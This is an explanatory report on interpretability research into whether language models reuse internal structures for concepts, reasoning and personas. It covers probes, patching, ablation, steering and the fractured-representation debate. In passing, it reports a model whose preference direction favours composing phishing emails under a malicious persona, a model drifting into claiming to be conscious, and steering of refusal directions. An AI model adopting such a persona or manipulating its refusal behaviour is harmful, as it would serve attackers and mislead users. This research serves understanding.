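# Reusable Internal Structures in Language Models: Evidence That Concepts, Reasoning Patterns and Personas Carry Across Contexts

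## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A large language model is a neural network that is first trained to predict text by computing how likely each possible continuation of a document is. This training produces the base model. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, says that accurate prediction requires learning "rich cognitive patterns", for example to continue the worked solution of a multiplication problem. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant.

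Language model assistants can behave consistently in ways that no one wrote into them as rules. If a user asks for a patient, slightly formal French teacher, the replies may still correct mistakes gently and use *vous* forty messages later, even after a discussion of train timetables. In a game of twenty questions, a model may keep choosing questions that split the remaining possibilities roughly in half, whether the hidden object is a giraffe or a corkscrew. A question about the causes of inflation, a complaint about the price of eggs and the same complaint in Spanish can all prompt explanations built from the same few ideas.

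One explanation for such cases is that a model forms internal structures, or *scaffolds*, that support particular concepts, reasoning patterns or personas (recurring profiles of traits, values and style). On this view, the same scaffolds become active, with some variation, in many different contexts. *Recruitment* means that a scaffold becomes active in a context and influences the output. A scaffold is *semi-stable* if most relevant contexts recruit it but its strength or role varies with the wording, the earlier conversation or the persona.

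In this report, a "scaffold" is part of the model's own computation. Developers of AI agents use the word differently, for the code that gives a model tools and runs it in a loop. *Beyond Direct Gains*, a paper on mathematics problems, uses it for helpful text placed in the prompt.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, defines a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across contexts. This definition assumes reuse, so researchers still have to test whether models contain anything that fits it. *Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models* illustrates what a reusable reasoning pattern might look like. Its method groups a model's internal states during tasks such as route planning and competition mathematics, derives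 a vector for each recurring reasoning step, and adds that vector back into the computation to see whether the reasoning changes.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the vector and adds its own result to it, and researchers call this running total, one at each token position, the *residual stream*. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

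stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The stream at any depth is therefore the initial vector plus everything the layers have added so far, which lets researchers study what each part contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling step picks one.

The two kinds of output in the sum come from *attention heads* and *MLP blocks* (multi-layer perceptrons). Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. For every token, a head computes a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the content. At a later token, it computes a query, compares it with the earlier keys and brings in the values whose keys match best. MLP blocks transform the information at each position separately and often retrieve facts. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) illustrate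 this in *Where is the Mind?* with the words "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head carries the first name to the position of the second, MLP blocks combine the two and retrieve the link to basketball, and another head carries that link to the last position, where the model predicts the next word.

The software that runs a model normally saves the keys and values of earlier tokens. Earlier processing shapes later output through this store, the *KV cache*, which can carry a lot of information. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Keys, values and residual streams are all *activations*, numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular text. The *weights* are the numbers that training has set, and they stay the same from one text to the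 next.

Researchers look for *directions*, which are lines in the space of activations along which position tracks a concept or trait. They measure how strongly a text involves the concept by projecting the activation vector onto the line. A single neuron is usually a poor place to look for a concept, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that concepts lie along directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since some representations are curved or spread over several interacting subspaces. They also warn that a direction that changes whether a model refuses a request may be only one of several ways the model encodes refusal.

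### Stored in the weights, or built from the text

"Reuse" can mean two things here, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A model can reuse a structure that it learned during training and that is stored in its weights, which may become active in thousands of unrelated conversations. The structure that lets a model recognise a request for a patient teacher must be of this kind, since it exists before the user types anything. A model can also build a structure while reading a particular text and reuse it later in that text. For example, the weights don't contain the fact that this learner is called Inès and keeps mixing up *tu* and *vous*, so the model has to build a representation of it from the conversation and retrieve it twenty messages later.

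For example, when Claude was asked to rhyme with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for the word "rabbit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In Beckmann and Butlin's retelling of the experiment, attention carries that feature forward while the model writes a line that ends with the planned word. The concept of a rabbit comes from the model's weights, but its role as the ending of this line exists only in this text.

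They also tested whether a persona depends on such carried material. They took a conversation in which an open model, Qwen 3 32B, had drifted into speaking as a conscious being. Without changing the visible transcript, they edited the cached keys and values at the model's own past tokens, shifting them towards the ordinary assistant. Across ten samples of the question "who are you?", the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited model always called itself a "language model". This is a preliminary experiment on one model, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model works out its persona afresh from the words alone.

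A model with no memory between conversations can have both kinds of structure. Closing a conversation discards the cache but leaves the weights unchanged. Moving a conversation to another server often discards the cache too, but the same model then recomputes nearly the same activations from the transcript. A different model given that transcript would compute different activations and might plan a different rhyme.

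Where retrieving a structure ends and building one begins is a research question. The central hypothesis of *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) is that models trained to reason at length gradually refine their representations of the objects in a problem, until these reflect the problem's structure more than the ordinary meanings of its words. The test for a structure built this way is whether the model uses it again later in the same text. It would not appear in the next conversation, and its absence there would not be evidence against it.

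### Five tests

The minimum requirement is *recurrence*, meaning that the structure has to appear in contexts that differ in wording, language or setting. If the inflation question, the complaint about eggs and its Spanish version activated sets of directions with nothing in common, the claim would fail for that topic.

A structure can recur and still do nothing. *Causal use* requires that the output depend on it, and philosophers who write about representation in neural networks often set a similar condition, as with the "use criterion" that *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses. Barez and colleagues give a measure of necessity,

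necessity = 1 − (performance with the structure removed ÷ normal performance)

which is 0 when removal costs nothing and 1 when it destroys the behaviour. They pair it with sufficiency, the share of performance that survives when everything except the structure is replaced by neutral values. The claim suffers if removing the supposed scaffold hurts no more than removing a random set of parts of the same size.

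*Specificity* excludes machinery that every task needs. Removing such machinery would stop a model from explaining inflation, even though it isn't specific to that topic. If removing the proposed structure harms unrelated tasks just as much, that counts against the claim.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) shows that model components can meet the recurrence requirement within a task without being specific to that task. The study examined circuits, sets of connected components that together produce a behaviour, for six tasks in five models. When circuits were measured in whole attention heads and MLP blocks, a median of 88.6 per cent of the circuit for a single example consisted of components that recurred in at least half of the task's examples. Yet removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.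 When circuits were measured in individual neurons, recurrence fell to 3.9 per cent, while the difference in accuracy loss rose to 29.4 points. Li and Subramani allow that the overlap between tasks may reflect reusable operations that help models generalise. That would still be reuse, but not a scaffold for any one concept or strategy.

*Reach* is whether a structure works on new content. A structure found in one sample of texts should also work for names, subjects and languages outside that sample. If a "halve the possibilities" structure works for animals but fails for kitchen tools, it is specific to animals rather than a general strategy.

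*Stability* means that the structure should keep its role as a conversation grows. It would count against the claim if a direction that tracked the teacher persona at message five tracked something else, or nothing, at message forty. The word "semi-stable" allows for a weaker signal at message forty. But if any amount of variation is acceptable, no result can refute the claim, so the variation should depend on something researchers can specify in advance, such as a change of persona or a long digression.

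A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet illustrates the first three tests. Templeton and colleagues found a direction that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in indirect descriptions and in images. It reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model produced statements that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take this as evidence that a single representation unifies many descriptions and that the model uses it. The evidence for recurrence is good, but the evidence for causal use is incomplete. Forcing a direction far beyond its natural range shows that it *can* drive the output, but not how much ordinary answers about bridges depend on it.

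### What behaviour leaves open

Steady behaviour across contexts is not enough to establish a shared internal structure, because two networks can behave identically and be organised quite differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. One was evolved on Picbreeder, a system where people breed images by choosing the ones they like, and the other was trained conventionally to reproduce the finished image. In the evolved network, changing one particular weight smoothly opens the skull's mouth, while changes to the conventionally trained network mostly distort the picture in no orderly way.

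Kumar and colleagues hypothesize from this that conventional training tends to produce "fractured" representations, in which separate parts of the network handle the same concept in different contexts. This is the most direct rival to the scaffold claim. A model might do arithmetic with one mechanism in calculus problems and another in physics problems. As long as both mechanisms give right answers, the model's transcripts look exactly like those of a model that uses one mechanism for both.

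Further training can expose the difference. In a follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) began with networks that fitted a target equally well. They repeatedly trained the networks on part of the input range, towards a variation of the target and back again, then measured how much the fit had worsened on the rest of the range. Networks that encoded a regularity once and reused it deteriorated much less than fractured ones, provided that the variation suited the way they had encoded the regularity. These are toy networks that draw one image or fit one curve. They show that identical output can hide fracture, but not how common fracture is in language models.

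Inconsistent answers also don't show that a model lacks a shared structure. A model may contain one and still answer unevenly because one phrasing did not activate it, a cruder shortcut outweighed it, or sampling picked an unlikely token. A change of persona can even reverse the output while the structure keeps its role. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that encodes how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for composing a phishing email, but in a malicious persona it becomes strongly active for phishing. Someone who saw only the two personas' answers would conclude that the model has no consistent preferences.

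Behavioural tests are still important because they show whether there is any consistency in the model's behaviour to explain, and which rewordings break it.

### Probes, patching, ablation and steering

Suppose researchers suspect that a model has a scaffold for the concept *vegetarian* and want to look for it inside the model. They write pairs of texts such as "Mara gave up meat years ago. At the restaurant she ordered the" and "Mara loves a good steak. At the restaurant she ordered the". The model gives "lentil" a higher probability than "ribeye" after the first text, and the reverse after the second.

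A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. The researchers run several hundred such texts through the model, record the residual stream at the last token in some middle layer, and train the probe to separate vegetarian diners from the rest. If it also succeeds on "Mara doesn't eat animals", or on a French translation that was not used in training, that is evidence of recurrence and reach. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that high accuracy does not show that the model itself uses the information, so causal use remains an open question. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. A successful probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. A probe may also learn the wrong concept when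 several concepts always vary together in the data. If every vegetarian in the sample also jogs and drinks green tea, the probe may have learned to detect healthy living instead of vegetarianism.

*Patching* replaces activations in one run with those from another. The researchers save the residual stream from the meatless text, paste it into the steak text at the corresponding place, and check whether "lentil" becomes more likely relative to "ribeye". Both texts mention Mara, a restaurant and an order, so the swap isolates the diet from whatever the model uses to process restaurants in general. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of the swap matters. Pasting the meatless activations into the steak run tests whether they are sufficient to produce the vegetarian order, while pasting the steak activations into the meatless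 run tests whether the meatless ones are necessary for it. If two attention heads each carry the diet independently, replacing either head's activations in the meatless run leaves the order unchanged, even though pasting either head's meatless activations into the steak run produces the vegetarian order.

Patching therefore provides evidence about causal use. If the source text is worded differently, or the target text is about a different diner, it also provides evidence about recurrence and reach. The results hold only for the kinds of prompt that the researchers tried. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) points out a subtler problem, which is that a patch along a direction can change the output even when the behaviour does not normally depend on that direction.

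*Ablation* removes a component or direction, or sets it to zero. Here the researchers subtract the "vegetarian" direction from the stream and see whether "lentil" loses its lead, with a random direction as a control. If they also measure the model's arithmetic and spelling, they test specificity as well as causal use. A null result is hard to interpret, because networks sometimes compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over when researchers disable the usual ones. They cite work in which the backups restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect, which can make a component look less than a third as important as it is.

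*Steering* adds a direction to the model's activations. For example, researchers can take a text that says nothing about diet, "Tom sat down and ordered the", add the vegetarian direction, and check whether meat dishes become less likely. If they do, this is evidence of causal influence and, because the text is new, of reach. It is evidence of specificity only if the researchers also check for side effects, such as wine becoming less likely too. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the results depend heavily on the layer, the steering strength, the prompts and the model's architecture, and that steering may activate an unintended, correlated feature. Joshi and colleagues also point to cases in which a probe was accurate but steering with its direction did not reliably control behaviour.

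Any of the four methods can test stability, but only with a prompt longer than one line. The researchers would need a text in which Mara talks about her job for twenty paragraphs and then returns to the restaurant, and they would have to measure again after her return.

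## Arguments from philosophy and learning theory

Gareth Evans gave an influential account of what it takes to have a concept in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). According to his *generality constraint*, someone who can think that Mara is a vegetarian and that Tom is tall must also be able to think that Mara is tall and that Tom is a vegetarian. In general, anyone who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* must also be able to think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*, at least within a reasonable range of things and properties. Someone who could apply "vegetarian" only to Mara would not have the concept.

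The constraint describes thinkers under good conditions, so a person who loses one of these thoughts after a head injury does not refute it. Philosophers also disagree about how strong it should be. *The generality of particular thought* raises objections to two arguments for a strong version and offers a new argument for a weaker one. If the constraint allows this much leeway for people, a single odd failure does not show that a language model lacks a concept. Failure on every combination outside its training text would be stronger evidence.

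*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) turns a similar observation into an argument about neural networks. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book might not, because they could have memorised one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn call the link between such abilities *systematicity*. They explain it by shared parts, since the two sentences put the same words into different places in one pattern. They argue that thoughts are linked in the same way, so mental representations must have shared parts too. They conclude that the mind is not a neural network at the level of thought, although a network could implement a system that has such parts.

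They also describe how a network could get this wrong. It might have one unit for John as the lover and an unrelated unit for John as the person loved. It could then represent both sentences, but nothing would connect the two abilities. This is close to what Kumar and colleagues now call a fractured representation.

Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that systematicity concerns grammar, not vocabulary. A learner can master "cat" without knowing what "deciduous conifer" means. The argument therefore supports shared mechanisms for combining concepts, but it gives no reason to expect a model's knowledge of any one topic, such as inflation, to be coherent.

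McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, sets out a dilemma for defenders of neural networks. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they fail as a theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing a language-like system of symbols, they are no alternative to that system. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several early network models that people had offered as ways out of the dilemma, and finds it generally unclear whether they escape it. The scaffold claim is compatible with either outcome, since a network that implements shared parts still has them.

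The claim does depend on inferring shared parts from linked abilities, and this inference is weaker for language models than for people. People have never heard most of the sentences they can understand, but a language model's training text is so large that it may well cover both members of a pair. Separate mechanisms could then account for the two abilities.

Psychologists arrived at a looser idea of shared structure. In *Remembering* (1932), Frederic Bartlett described how English readers retold a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts". Their versions became more familiar, with canoes turning into boats and the ghosts fading or being given ordinary explanations. Bartlett attributed this to *schemas*, organised remains of past experience that shape how people take in and reconstruct new material. Jean Piaget used a related idea to explain child development. An infant applies a habit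 of grasping to a new toy (assimilation) and adjusts the habit when the toy does not fit the hand (accommodation).

Schemas resemble semi-stable scaffolds more than Fodor and Pylyshyn's symbols do, because they change to fit the material. The analogy is limited because a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so anything like accommodation must happen in its activations or during further training. Bartlett and Piaget also inferred their schemas from behaviour, without access to the mechanism.

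### Representation or table look-up

Cameron Yetman discusses the problem of coverage in *Representation in large language models*. The rival to explanations based on representation is that a model works as a look-up table, a stored list of inputs with their outputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 13, but a system that represents numbers and has a procedure for combining them can work it out.

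According to Yetman, an internal state *R* represents a feature *z* if it meets four conditions. *R* carries information about *z*, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to *z*, and *R* plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The information condition has a standard measure:

information = H(R) − H(R | z)

Here H(R) is the average surprise at the value of *R*, and H(R | z) is the surprise that remains once *z* is known. The difference is zero if *R* and *z* are independent. Carrying information is easy, which is why the other conditions matter. A map of Toronto carries information about the printer's ink as well as the streets, but it represents only the streets, because a driver's route depends on those.

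One of Yetman's two main cases is Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues trained this transformer on millions of lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the game tree. When they tested it on ordinary games, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal, compared with 99.99 per cent for the original. In the other case, Patel and Pavlick showed a language model sixty pairs of numerical colour codes and colour names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time. The figure was 36 per cent when they rotated the whole colour space, which made every pairing new but kept the relations between colours the same, and 13 per cent when they scrambled the pairs at random.

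A defender of look-up could answer that the table allows approximate matches. A translation table that sorts words by pairs of letters would file the unknown word "kitty" with "kitten" and return *chaton*. Yetman replies that such a system already uses representations, because it compares its input with stored features. The reply works, but it relies on a weak sense of "representation" that includes stored letter pairs, which fall far short of a scaffold for a concept.

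Yetman's case rests on both behaviour and an intervention. Behaviour alone can leave the method unclear, since someone who reaches an unfamiliar school may have used a map or tried every street. Nanda and colleagues found directions in Othello-GPT that tracked whether each square was "mine", "yours" or empty. When they flipped a square by adding a vector to the residual stream, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

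Kumar and colleagues also cite Othello-GPT, but as evidence for their own side. A later analysis found that the model updates the board with a large collection of local rules, such as one that applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The two findings are compatible because Othello-GPT keeps the board in a common format that later computation can read, but fills in that format using many separate rules. Evidence of reuse at one point in a computation therefore provides little information about the steps before it.

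### Four standards for a belief

To count as a belief, a representation has to do more than stand for something. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to decide what to write. In one of their examples, a model recommends an umbrella to a user who is going out in the rain, does not want to get wet, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. They use four standards to assess whether the model believes that umbrellas keep people dry, and a representation can meet each standard to varying degrees.

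*Accuracy* requires the tag to match the facts in areas where the model ought to know them. A probe for truth should classify "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and "apples help keep people dry" as false. But the probe may have learned a property that only coincides with truth in the data, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes that had scored over 80 per cent on common facts. Accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated sentences, which the original data lacked.

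*Coherence* requires that if "umbrellas help keep people dry" counts as true, its negation counts as false, and the sentence still counts as true when it is reworded or joined to another truth. Researchers can check this without knowing the answer. For example, they don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but exactly one of those claims should count as true. However, being believed by most Westerners is nearly as coherent a property as truth, so this check may not distinguish the two.

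*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work for claims about umbrellas, the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against it, since the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count uniformity as a pragmatic standard, because a representation that nobody can locate in a new domain helps an interpreter little. They expect better methods to reveal more uniformity.

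*Use* requires the model's output to depend on the tag as it should depend on a belief. If researchers push the activation for the umbrella sentence towards falsehood, the model should switch to recommending the newspaper, which offers some protection. If it recommended the apple, that would look more like damage than a change of belief.

Uniformity overlaps with recurrence and reach, and use overlaps with causal use. None of the four standards corresponds to specificity, and Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave stability over time open. A truth tag that met all four standards would be a very general scaffold that served every topic, so it would not show that the model has a scaffold for a particular topic such as umbrellas.

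### Beliefs as predictions and beliefs as states

*Interpretationists* attribute beliefs by how well they explain a system's behaviour. On Goldstein and Lederman's formulation, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough, so the beliefs need not be identifiable inside the system. *Representationalists* also require an internal state that plays the right role. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief do not require such states. They look inside language models because we have much better access to a model's workings than to a person's, and less behavioural evidence. For example, researchers cannot find out how confident a model is by offering it money for accurate forecasts.

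Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the interpretationist condition into a test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have kidney disease, games of the deception game Werewolf, and social science experiments with unknown results. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and others about decisions or bets. They then tried to account for all 16 answers with a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's inferred degree of belief. For yes-or-no decisions they assumed that

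logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), α and β belong to the question, and *z* belongs to the case. They inferred *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order between 80 and 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models did much worse. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

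An interpretationist can take this as good evidence that the capable models have beliefs about, for example, a patient's kidneys. A representationalist cannot yet agree, because sixteen separate mechanisms that each estimated the risk competently from the same patient data would also give answers that fit a single number. Smolin and Wilder did not examine the models' internals, so their results cannot distinguish these mechanisms from one shared state.

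The disagreement can also run the other way. Yetman imagines a driver who has an accurate map of Toronto but reliably gets lost because he lines up its compass backwards. An interpretationist who saw only the route might credit the driver with false beliefs about the city, or with none. A representationalist who looked into the car would find an accurate representation in constant use. Supporting the scaffold claim requires the representationalist's kind of evidence, which comes from looking inside the system.

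### Why training might reward reuse

One argument for expecting shared structure is that a model lacks the space to store every sentence it is trained on, so training should favour structures that apply to many sentences. Yetman notes in support that, mathematically, the best predictor of a body of data is also its best compressor, and compression exploits regularities.

Lack of space cannot be the whole explanation, however. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, reviews experiments in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks with millions of weights on randomly labelled data. The networks fitted the labels perfectly, which they could only do by memorising them, because random labels contain no pattern. The same kinds of network generalised well when the labels were real, even though they had room to memorise, so something about the structure of the data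 or the course of training must have mattered. Space is a tighter limit for language models, which usually train on far more text than they could memorise. Even so, a model can be fractured if it has room for just a few redundant copies of a mechanism, and those take up little capacity.

A more exact version of the argument concerns the number of dimensions that a model needs. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) considers a world made of several parts, each with its own hidden state. If part *n* takes dₙ numbers to describe, then

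tracking all the combinations: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N dimensions

tracking each part separately: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1) dimensions

With ten parts that can each take three values, the first method needs 59,049 dimensions and the second needs 20. The paper reports that transformers learn the second method. Tracking the parts separately loses nothing as long as they are independent given the text so far. Real text often breaks that condition. For example, a French teacher is more likely than a mechanic to bring up the subjunctive. When topic and speaker are linked, tracking them separately discards information that would help prediction, so training rewards mixing them.

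Another argument for reusable structure comes from the content of text. The same relations, such as cause, ownership and sum, occur in many different settings. A document also usually has an author whose knowledge and manner persist from one paragraph to the next, so working out early who is writing improves later predictions, an idea behind the persona selection model. Shared structure is therefore useful for prediction, but that does not guarantee that training will produce it. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered nine in all three trials. Asked to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered ten in all three. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, perhaps because it had learned one method of addition for both kinds of object, or because it had enough practice with each to get them right separately.

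The last argument explains why shared structure might take the form of directions. Suppose that training gives every word *w* a vector v(w), and every neighbouring word *c* a vector u(c), such that

v(w) · u(c) = log [ p(c | w) / p(c) ]

The product then measures how much more often *c* appears near *w* than it does in general. Subtracting the equation for "queen" from the one for "king" gives

(v(king) − v(queen)) · u(c) = log [ p(c | king) / p(c | queen) ]

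If "man" and "woman" have the same ratio as the other pair for every neighbour *c*, the right-hand side is the same for both pairs. If the neighbour vectors also cover every dimension of the space, the two differences must be equal, so the space has one direction for gender.

Real words satisfy this only roughly, because "queen" also appears near "bee" and "king" near "crab". The derivation also assumes one fixed vector per word, which a transformer has only at its input. A similar equation holds at the transformer's output, where the relative log-probabilities of the next tokens depend linearly on the final residual stream, apart from some rescaling. A feature that shifts these log-probabilities in the same way in many texts should therefore appear as a shared direction in the final residual stream, but nothing guarantees this in the middle layers. Even where a shared direction exists, it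 doesn't show how the model computes a text's position along it, as Othello-GPT's local rules illustrate.

### The argument for fracture

Kumar and colleagues suspect that conventional training fractures concepts. This training uses *gradient descent* towards one fixed objective, repeatedly adjusting all the weights a little to reduce the error. They expect the resulting representations to be *entangled* as well, so that changing one feature also changes others that should be independent of it. For example, changing the hair colour in a generated picture might also change the trees in the background. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent factors separate.

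The difference is visible in their two skull-drawing networks, because each neuron's output across all pixel positions forms a picture. They rearranged the evolved Picbreeder network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes, then trained a copy from random weights until it drew the same skull. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the layers show a patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output.

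Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network is equally orderly, but in a way that single neurons don't show. They redescribed the activations along their main axes of variation and also changed the weights in random directions, which does not depend on any choice of units. The evolved network's skull still varied in meaningful ways, and the trained network's skull still lost its structure.

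They attribute the difference largely to the order of discovery. Picbreeder's users found symmetry between the 20th and 36th steps of the skull's ancestry, well before any image looked like a skull, and later images inherited it. The other network was trained directly on the finished image. Earlier work by Woolley and Stanley suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. When they used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as explicit targets, the resulting networks needed more neurons and connections than the originals.

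It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. The skull corresponds to everything a network does across all its inputs, not to a single answer, so the analogy is broader than it looks. But a network that draws only one skull gains little from representing symmetry in general, whereas a language model encounters the same relation in millions of texts. Kumar and colleagues wonder whether training on trillions of skulls would unify the representation. Transformers also apply the same weights at every token position, a form of reuse that the skull networks lack. However, a language model learns arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it has a general arithmetic skill to use. When material is rare in the training data, training puts little pressure on the model to replace such makeshift versions later.

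Their behavioural evidence from newer models is suggestive at best. In April 2025, GPT-4o correctly replaced the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list in all three trials, but failed all three times with the words of a sentence. It might have had separate procedures for numbers and words, but a single procedure for counting positions could also produce these results, because grammar can conflict with the instruction when the items are words. For example, replacing "I" in "I am coming" creates pressure to change "am" as well.

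### Replies and follow-ups

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis in causal terms, noting that two representations can match on all observations and still differ under intervention.

Freeborn takes a middle position, the "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, deep networks often capture real regularities well enough to predict new cases, but their competence tends to be spread over locally reliable fragments, whereas a scientific theory has a small set of reusable principles. Freeborn draws examples from areas such as geometry, algebra and games, and leaves language models for separate treatment.

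There is also evidence that gradient descent can keep factors separate. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) studied recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, on a task of inferring hidden variables from a series of observations. A network with a fixed interior, in which only the input and output connections were trained, kept the variables separate after the first observation but had mixed them up by the last. A fully trained network kept them separate to the end, as an ideal reasoner would. The task is small and artificial, but the result is evidence against generalizing from the skull to gradient descent as a whole.

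Other follow-ups try to produce unified representations deliberately. Lehman and Stanley gave new networks an extra training objective of imitating the internal representations of unified ones, and found that this reduced forgetting. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes learning such an objective with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input. The autoencoder would be used to model and encourage the regular activation patterns seen in Picbreeder networks. Both approaches add to conventional training, so they are consistent with the original criticism of it.

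Lehman and Stanley also describe a complication in looking for scaffolds. Between −1 and 1, the function y = |x| is a V. A network could encode it as a V that continues forever or as one tooth of an endless zigzag. Both encodings are unified, and both fit the data perfectly. So even if a model reuses one structure throughout its training examples, researchers may misidentify the regularity it encodes, and only a test of reach, on inputs outside the original range, would show the mistake.

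### When shared structure forms

If the order of learning matters as much as Kumar and colleagues suggest, it is useful to study how shared structure forms during training. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, examined copies of two small open language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, saved at seven points in training. For each copy they trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They matched features from one copy to the next by comparing which tokens activated them. About 50 features in each model (51 and 49), which the study calls "carriers", were stable in at least four of the six copies saved after training began.

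Most carriers formed early. After the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, 73 per cent of the eventual carriers in the smaller model and 59 per cent in the larger were already present, although the smaller model still predicted text badly. Roughly a third were weakly active before training, in the random initial weights. By step 1,000, the tokens that activated a carrier were largely settled, but the direction it added to the residual stream was little closer to its final direction than a random one would be. When Stecher and colleagues put the early directions back into the finished models, predictions deteriorated about as much as when they removed the carriers. This suggests that a model can learn early which contexts activate a feature but take most of its training to learn what the feature does there. Whole circuits need not develop in the same way, and their consistency can decline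 during training.

To test how much the models depend on the carriers, Stecher and colleagues removed all the carriers at once and measured the rise in prediction error in nats, a unit of average surprise. For comparison, they did the same with two groups of about the same size, one of broad features that had not persisted and one of narrow features.

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
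|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals. In the larger model, the carriers clearly matter more than either comparison group. In the smaller model, the carriers' interval overlaps with that of the broad features, so the advantage of persistence is uncertain. The method may also favour broad features, because a feature that responds to many tokens is easier to match between copies.

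The carriers do well on recurrence and causal use, but they are poor candidates for scaffolds of particular concepts. Some respond to discourse markers or more abstract properties of a text. But the ones that account for most of the damage track byte boundaries, which a model needs to do for text on any subject.

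## Behaviour when questions and games are reworded

If a model uses the same internal structure for a topic however a prompt is phrased, rewording the prompt should change its answers little. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model. They change the wording, order or layout of a question or game while keeping its content fixed, then compare the outputs.

In early tests, models coped poorly with superficial changes to prompts. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared many equivalent layouts of the same prompts, which differed in details such as spacing and punctuation. The choice of layout changed one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

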